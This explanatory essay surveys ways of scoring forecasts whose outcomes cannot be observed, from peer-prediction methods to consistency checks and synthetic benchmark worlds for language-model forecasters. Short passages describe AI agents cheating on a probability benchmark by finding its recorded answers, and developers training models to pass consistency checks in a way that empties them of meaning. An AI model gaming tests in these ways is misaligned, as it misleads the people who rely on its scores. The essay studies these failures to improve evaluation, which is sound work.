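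A scoring rule stays proper even if the forecast might never be scored. If the chance of scoring is 8%, every expected score shrinks to 8% of its usual size, so the honest probability is still the best one to report.

In 2019 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, started a programme to rate how well the findings of about 3,000 social-science publications would hold up. Its teams could repeat only about 250 studies. Liu, Gordon and colleagues, who collected forecasts for the programme, warn in *Replication Markets* (2020) that forecasters who can guess which studies the teams will pick may work hard on those and neglect the rest.

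Scoring forecasts on counterfactual questions requires some randomness in the decision. Suppose a company asks forecasters how well each of two products would sell, then launches the favourite. It will never see the other product's sales, so it can't use a proper scoring rule for those forecasts. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) describes the standard solution, which is to choose at random but with unequal chances. If the company launches the favourite 95% of the time, it can multiply the scores for the other product by 20 when it launches that one, so that no forecast loses weight on average. But the company must then sometimes launch a product it expects to fail, and few governments would choose a pandemic policy this way. The forecasters' rewards also depend heavily on luck.

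It is tempting to ask two conditional questions instead, one about deaths if the government imposes a mandate and one about deaths if it doesn't. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, explain why the difference between the answers isn't the effect of the mandate. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Epidemic | Chance | Deaths without a mandate | Deaths with a mandate | Chance that the government imposes one |
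|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50% | 400,000 | 360,000 | 80% |
| Mild | 50% | 100,000 | 90,000 | 20% |

The mask mandate saves 25,000 lives on average. But a mandate is a sign that the epidemic is severe, so the correct conditional forecasts are 306,000 deaths with a mandate and 160,000 without one. A forecaster who is sure that masks work should still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one.

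Karger and colleagues therefore ask forecasters to suppose that the government imposes the policy immediately, with everything else the same. That is the causal question policymakers care about, but nobody will ever observe what happens both with and without the policy.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

The simplest substitute for an outcome is another person's answer. Lehmann describes a game that rewards two players for labelling a picture in the same way. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because her partner probably won't know the species. Rewarding agreement discourages people from using knowledge that others lack.

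Proxy scoring, which Witkowski and colleagues proposed in 2017, replaces the outcome with a stand-in, such as the group's average forecast. With the Brier score, a forecaster who says p when the average is m gets a penalty of (p − m)². She does best by reporting what she expects the average to be. This will match her own belief if she thinks the average will be a better estimate than hers and has no reason to expect it to be higher or lower. Lehmann reviews an experiment on unlikely events in which proxy scoring and the Brier score improved accuracy by about the same amount over simply asking people.

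In 2004 the economist Dražen Prelec proposed a method that can also reward minority opinions. His "Bayesian truth serum" asks each person for her own answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. Her answer then earns

ln(share of people who gave it / share that people predicted)

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. She also earns a separate score for how well she predicted the shares.

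Suppose we ask 100 people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65 say yes. They expect 90% of people to agree with them. The other 35 know the capital is Harrisburg, but they know Philadelphia is a common wrong answer, so they expect 70% of people to say yes.

| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 65% | 82% | −0.24 |
| No | 35% | 15% | +0.87 |

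Prelec proved that, in a large crowd with the same prior beliefs, nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. Each person treats her own opinion as evidence of how common it is, so she expects it to be more common than others predict.

The method rewards honest answers even when they are wrong. If 10% of people say the Moon landings were faked and the crowd had predicted 5%, everyone who gives that answer earns 0.69. The method also uses a fixed list of answers, so to score someone's confidence we would have to offer ranges such as 60–70% as the options.

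### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring divides forecasters with good records into two groups and rewards each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. Karger and colleagues hoped forecasters would make their own best estimates because they would expect the other group to do the same.

Other results can also be stable. In one of their examples, three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. It is stable for everyone to say 500 million after careful modelling, because anyone who gave a different number would lose the prize, but for the same reason it is also stable for everyone to say zero without doing any work. Saying zero stops being stable if everyone knows that at least one of the three always works carefully, and expects careful work to lead to the same number.

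A forecaster with private information also has a reason to leave it out of her forecast. If she alone has read an important article in a language few people know, using it will move her forecast away from the other group's median. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the whole team will miss it only 0.5% of the time, though people who use the same search engine don't search independently.

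Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers they could check. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. They were randomly assigned to three groups. The first could win bonuses for accuracy, the second for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third by lottery. A separate group of 17 superforecasters answered the same questions.

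| Group | People | Bonus depended on | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | Luck | −0.34 |
| Reciprocal | 428 | Matching superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Brier | 423 | Matching outcomes | −0.53 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | Matching outcomes | −0.87 |

Errors are on a standardized scale where lower is better and the control group's average is zero. The reciprocal group did clearly better than the control group and about as well as the Brier group, which was rewarded for accuracy. On a second measure, which covered people's ranges as well as their central estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group (−0.51 against −0.61).

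The experiment shows that people try harder when they have a respected target to match. It is weaker evidence for the full method because, as Lehmann points out, the participants predicted a separate expert panel rather than another group like their own. The experts were competing to match real outcomes. With a question about the next century, the two groups would be predicting each other, and neither would have a real outcome to match.

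In a second study, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 11 policies and two combinations of policies would affect American Covid deaths. The teams largely agreed, and Karger and colleagues argue that the resulting recommendations hold up in hindsight. Hindsight is better evidence for the recommendations than the teams' agreement, because the prize rewarded agreement.

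### Correcting for a stand-in's mistakes

Sometimes we have a stand-in for the outcome and know how often it is wrong. Suppose a panel of doctors reviews an AI's medical claims, accepting 10% of the false ones and rejecting 20% of the true ones. If a claim has a 70% chance of being true, the chance that the panel accepts it is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 59%. As with wrongly resolved forecasting questions, scoring the AI against the panel's verdicts would reward it for saying 59% instead of 70%.

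Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, show how to adjust the scores so that 70% is the best answer again. Write S(p,1) for the ordinary score of a forecast p if the claim is true and S(p,0) if it is false. Let e0 be the chance that the stand-in reads 1 when the truth is 0, and e1 the chance that it reads 0 when the truth is 1. We need two new scores, A for a reading of 1 and B for a reading of 0, that average out to the ordinary score whatever the truth is:

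(1 − e1)A + e1·B = S(p,1)

e0·A + (1 − e0)B = S(p,0)

To find A, multiply the first equation by (1 − e0) and the second by e1, then subtract. The terms in B cancel, which leaves

A = [(1 − e0)S(p,1) − e1·S(p,0)] / (1 − e0 − e1)

Eliminating A in the same way gives its twin

B = [(1 − e1)S(p,0) − e0·S(p,1)] / (1 − e0 − e1)

For the doctors, e0 is 0.1 and e1 is 0.2. A forecast of 70% has an ordinary Brier score of 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.49 if it is false. The new scores are

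A = (0.9 × 0.09 − 0.2 × 0.49) / 0.7 = −0.024

B = (0.8 × 0.49 − 0.1 × 0.09) / 0.7 = 0.547

If the claim is true, the panel accepts it 80% of the time, and the average score is 0.8 × (−0.024) + 0.2 × 0.547 = 0.09. If it is false, the average is 0.1 × (−0.024) + 0.9 × 0.547 = 0.49. Both match the ordinary scores, although no one has found out whether the claim is true. (A Brier score below zero looks odd, but only the average matters.)

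The correction makes each score noisier because it divides by 1 − e0 − e1, which widens the gap between the two possible scores from 0.40 to 0.57. Over a thousand such forecasts, the panel's mistakes would typically move the average score by about 0.007, which is tolerable. If both error rates were 45%, we would divide by 0.1, and the typical error would be about 0.06, enough to hide most differences between forecasters.

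The error rates must also be right for the claims being scored. Suppose the panel rejects 20% of true claims overall but 30% of those about rare diseases. For a rare-disease claim with a 70% chance of being true, the rule as we set it up would reward an AI for saying 60%. An error rate is a frequency in a reference class, so someone has to choose the class. If a question has no agreed test, nobody can measure how often a stand-in is wrong.

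Liu and Chen also show how to estimate the error rates from the forecasters themselves. We pick one forecaster's answer at random as the stand-in, and count how often one, two and three forecasters say yes to the same question. Suppose 60% of the claims are true, and forecasters make the same errors as the doctors but independently of one another. One forecaster says yes 52% of the time, two both say yes 38.8% of the time, and three all say yes 30.8% of the time. If we know that 60% of the claims are true, only one pair of error rates fits all three figures.

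If we don't know the share of true claims, we can estimate that too, as long as we know whether it is above or below half. Without that fact, we can't distinguish a crowd that is usually right from one that is usually wrong. For example, if 60% of claims are true and forecasters accept 80% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones, they produce the same agreement figures as they would if 40% were true and they accepted 10% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones.

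### Markets that resolve themselves

Forecasters can also build on one another's work. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market in which people take turns, each seeing all the earlier forecasts before adding her own. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability, so nobody knows in advance who will be last. If that probability is 5%, the market lasts for 20 forecasts on average.

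The final forecast then serves as the outcome. If it is r, someone who moved the market from q to p earns

r × ln(p/q) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

For example, someone who moves the forecast from 50% to 70% gains 0.25 if the final forecast is 90%, and loses 0.17 if it is 40%. Anyone who repeats the previous forecast gets nothing, so a crowd can't earn money by all giving the same number. The last few people get a flat fee, because the final forecaster doesn't know enough more than they do to judge their work fairly.

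Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under strong assumptions. Everyone must start from the same prior, reason perfectly, and know that everyone else does too. Each person's evidence must also be independent of everyone else's, given the truth. The proof depends on the final forecaster having seen all the earlier forecasts, so her forecast is a good proxy for the truth if the earlier ones contain enough separate pieces of evidence.

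They point out that ordinary prediction markets need nearly the same assumptions to guarantee honesty. But people who share a mistake may all get paid in a self-resolving market, whereas in an ordinary market they lose money once the outcome is known.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Suppose 99 forecasters have read a report that puts the chance of a disaster at 80%. One other forecaster has seen a correction that lowers it to 20%, and she knows the rest haven't. If the outcome were going to be known, she would expect a Brier score of 0.16 for saying 20% and 0.52 for saying 80%, where lower is better. Under proxy or reciprocal scoring, she would expect a penalty of about 0.36 for honestly saying 20% and almost none for repeating the mistaken 80%.

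The other methods also have trouble when the crowd is wrong. Surrogate scoring infers low error rates from high agreement, so it treats the crowd's mistake as fairly reliable evidence. Prelec's method does better if the crowd underestimates how many people will disagree with it, but it would also reward a lone dissenter who is wrong. In a self-resolving market, a forecaster's correction helps only if later forecasters recognize that she knows something they don't. If they think she is mistaken, the price will return to 80% and she will lose money.

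Real crowds usually do better than this. In *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) tested five peer-based scores, including proxy and surrogate scoring, on 14 sets of human forecasts. They used each score to pick the most promising forecasters without looking at any outcomes, then combined only those people's forecasts. The results were more accurate than those of four existing methods that combine everyone's forecasts, and the choice of score made no significant difference. So peer-based scores can identify good forecasters when people's errors differ enough to be detected by comparing their forecasts.

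Copies of one AI model are a much harder case. Suppose a model has the same error rates as the doctors and judges a set of claims of which 60% are true. It gets 16% of them wrong and says yes to 52%. If we use copies of the model as its peers and they all give the same answers, then any two or three copies will also all say yes to 52% of the claims. If we also have to estimate the share of true claims, the only estimate that fits is that 52% are true and the model never makes a mistake. The surrogate rule then becomes an ordinary Brier score that treats the model's own answers as the truth.

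| Confidence that every copy states in its answers | Score against other copies | Score against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.160 |
| 84% | 0.026 | 0.134 |

The second row is perfectly calibrated, and the scoring method would train it to become overconfident.

Copies could also mislead one another in a self-resolving market. Suppose the first copy's evidence raises its forecast from 50% to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If the second copy has the same evidence but treats the first's forecast as independent information, it will multiply the odds by 4 again and forecast 94%. A third copy making the same mistake will forecast 98.5%. A sensible copy would avoid it, but the market can't correct one that doesn't.

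Some randomness in the copies' answers would reveal questions the model answers inconsistently. Like repeated sampling, it wouldn't reveal a false date that the model gives every time. Using models from different companies should help, though models trained on much the same text may share some misconceptions.

### Whether related probabilities fit together

We can also test a forecaster without comparing it with others. If an AI gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning the same election, at least one number must be too high. Someone could sell it two tickets for 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the Democrats win and the other paying $1 if the Republicans win. The seller would take in $1.20 and pay out at most $1.

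*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, by Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), turned this idea into ten checks. They measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts, and counted a check as failed if the violation was at least as bad as giving an event and its opposite probabilities that total 110%. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed more than half of the checks on whether such pairs total 100%.

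Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models, with and without written reasoning, on questions that had already resolved, to find out whether more consistent models are also more accurate. These are the correlations between the size of the violations and the Brier score. A positive correlation means less consistent forecasters were less accurate.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news |
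|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A and B) is within its possible range | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A or B) is within its possible range | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The correlation of 0.92 is the highest of the 20 that used this measure of violations, and better models may just be better at both tasks. But the models' error rates on a standard knowledge test had correlations of only 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, so the conditional check tracked forecasting skill more closely than general knowledge did, at least among these models.

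Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to make related answers more consistent. The adjusted forecasts did better on the consistency checks used for the adjustment, but they didn't reliably improve on the other checks or on the Brier score, which measures accuracy against actual outcomes. A developer who trained a model to pass consistency checks could therefore make those checks useless as a sign of accuracy.

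A forecaster who says 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks. It fails the conditional check in the first row, because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%. But even passing every check is little evidence of accuracy. In the example where it rains on every odd day and never on an even one, a forecaster who is certain of the reverse has perfectly consistent probabilities and a Brier score of 1, the worst possible.

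Inconsistent forecasts give us a minimum error. If an AI gives 60% to an event and 60% to its opposite, at least one of those forecasts is off by 10 points or more, because the correct probabilities must add up to 100%. Consistent forecasts can still be off by any amount. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve in 2028, which will let us see whether the models that were most consistent beforehand were also the most accurate.

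### Similar questions that do resolve

Another approach is to score a forecaster on similar questions with known answers and assume that its calibration will carry over. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) did this for estimates of cybersecurity risk. In the Delphi method, a panel of experts give estimates and reasons, read an anonymous summary of the panel's responses, and can then revise their own. Lorenz and Fritz replaced the experts with copies of a language model, each playing a different specialist.

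The researchers might want to know how likely a ransomware attack on a regional hospital is to succeed. No one can observe that probability, so they tested the panel on three sets of cybersecurity tasks for AI agents. They hid one agent's success rate, showed the panel the other agents' results, and asked it to estimate the hidden rate. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, expected calibration error (ECE) was between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points.

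The typical estimate was off by more than that, 4.5 to 6.1 points, because ECE partly cancels errors in opposite directions. This was still much better than guessing the average of the other agents, which missed by 12 to 20 points. The panellists were worse at judging their own uncertainty. The ranges they considered plausible contained the true figure only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

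Lorenz and Fritz also checked whether the panel used its evidence. When they hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation between estimates and true success rates on two of the benchmarks fell from above 0.9 to below zero. This shows that the estimates depended on relevant information, and that the panel relied heavily on recognizing well-known AI systems. Nobody has comparable data on how often known criminals succeed in attacking hospitals.

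The test questions are supposed to be "of similar nature" to the real one, but someone has to decide what counts as similar. Predicting one row of a table from the others is close in subject to estimating the risk to a hospital, but its structure is more like predicting a student's exam mark from her classmates' marks. A security expert and a statistician could reasonably disagree about whether the low ECE is any use to the hospital. This is the reference class problem applied to whole tests instead of single cases.

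Graders can look at how quickly accuracy falls as the questions become less familiar. On one benchmark, the panel made its largest error about an agent that had outperformed every agent the panel was shown, so the panel had to extrapolate. Judging new risks often requires extrapolation too. Accuracy on familiar questions can also be unrelated to judgments about unfamiliar ones. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risks.

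As extra evidence, Lorenz and Fritz compared the AI panels with human experts in three earlier studies, including one on melting ice sheets. The panels and experts agreed on most quantities and differed most on distant projections and open-ended counts. But the models were trained on much of what the experts have read, so both may make the same mistakes. The comparison was more useful where they disagreed. In a ransomware study, one disagreement came from an ambiguous question, and clearer instructions made the estimates consistent.

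If a question has no agreed test, we can't look for similar questions in this way. For instance, no one has settled any question that closely resembles whether a chatbot is conscious.

### Worlds with known probabilities

Even when an outcome arrives, we can't tell from it what the right probability was. A designer can avoid this problem by inventing a world and calculating the probabilities in it. Suppose a company in that world defaults if it has at least two of three problems: weak cash flow, debt that is due soon, and bad management. The chance of debt being due soon is 50% and the chance of bad management is 30%, independently of each other. A forecaster who learns only that cash flow is weak should put the chance of default at 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 65%.

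Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) built three larger worlds of this kind for *ProbabilityBench*. One concerns whether a journal accepts a paper, another whether a company defaults, and the third whether an AI agent has hidden a secret in a file name. Software turns each case into a short memo that leaves out some of the facts. One memo describes a healthcare business with strong cash flow but limited access to new loans. Its exact chance of default is 12.3%.

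They score a stated probability q against the true probability b with

b × ln(b/q) + (1 − b) × ln((1 − b)/(1 − q))

which is the amount of log score that the forecaster expects to lose by saying q instead of b. It is zero only when the two are equal. For the healthcare business, saying 30% costs 0.088. This score needs no outcome and doesn't depend on luck.

Dai and colleagues tested 16 models, giving each 25 memos with known outcomes to learn from. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra was the most accurate on journal papers, and Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 led on the other two worlds. Models designed to output decisions instead of text were usually the best value for money.

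Known probabilities can also expose cheating. An AI agent that finds the recorded answers can correctly answer that a paper was rejected, even if the paper had an 86% chance of acceptance. Scored against the true probabilities, that answer has only a 14% chance of being right. The cheating agents had perfect accuracy on the recorded answers, but their accuracy against the true probabilities was lower than an honest forecaster could have achieved.

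The worlds are also useful for testing calibration measures. In two of them, the usual estimate of multicalibration error was above zero even for the true probabilities, because outcome frequencies in a finite sample differ from the true probabilities by chance. A developer who sees a small error on real data therefore can't assume that the model is miscalibrated.

These probabilities are exact for the information in the memo. In the simpler example, a memo that also revealed debt due soon would raise the right answer from 65% to 100%, and one that ruled it out would lower it to 30%. Each answer is correct for its memo, and the designer chooses between them by deciding what to hide. The designer also invents the rules, so a model that knows a lot about real companies may have to ignore some of what it knows to do well. A good score shows that a model can learn probabilities from examples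 and state them accurately, but it is weaker evidence about the model's estimates for real companies.

### Replaying a game

A computer game can provide a more complicated world. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can replay a game from the same saved position many times to see how often something happens. They can also change one thing in the saved position and measure the effect directly.

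Suppose they want to know how declaring war affects a player's chance of losing her capital. These numbers are invented:

| How the war starts | Capital lost if there is a war | Capital lost if there is no war |
|---|---|---|
| The player decides | 10% | 25% |
| The researchers decide | 30% | 20% |

The first row answers the conditional question. Players mostly attack when their armies are strong, so a war is a sign that the capital is safe. The second row answers the causal question and shows that war makes losing the capital more likely. With 200 replays of each kind, the typical error in that 10-point effect would be about 4 points. An AI that confused the two questions would recommend war as a way to keep the capital safe, when war puts it at greater risk.

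About a year before Alexander's report, the Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they partly misunderstood the questions. The experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement. They think AI is still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but wouldn't guess how it compares with an ordinary intelligent person.

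Alexander also describes a way to build causal forecasts out of conditional ones. In the mask example, we could ask for separate forecasts for severe and mild epidemics. Within each, the mandate reduces deaths by 10%, and the misleading difference disappears. Ten yes-or-no factors would produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human forecaster but manageable for an AI. At least one company already does something similar, though no study has tested how well it works. The method depends on listing the factors that matter, and someone who left out severity would still conclude that mask mandates increase deaths.

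Alexander argues that, although the real world is harder to forecast than *Freeciv*, the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting may be similar in both. That is a reasonable starting assumption, but a game has fixed rules, and a model can learn which factors matter by reading about the game. A model that confused conditional and causal questions even in *Freeciv* would be a poor choice for advice on mask mandates. A model that did well would still need testing on real policies, ideally starting with the few that governments have introduced at random.
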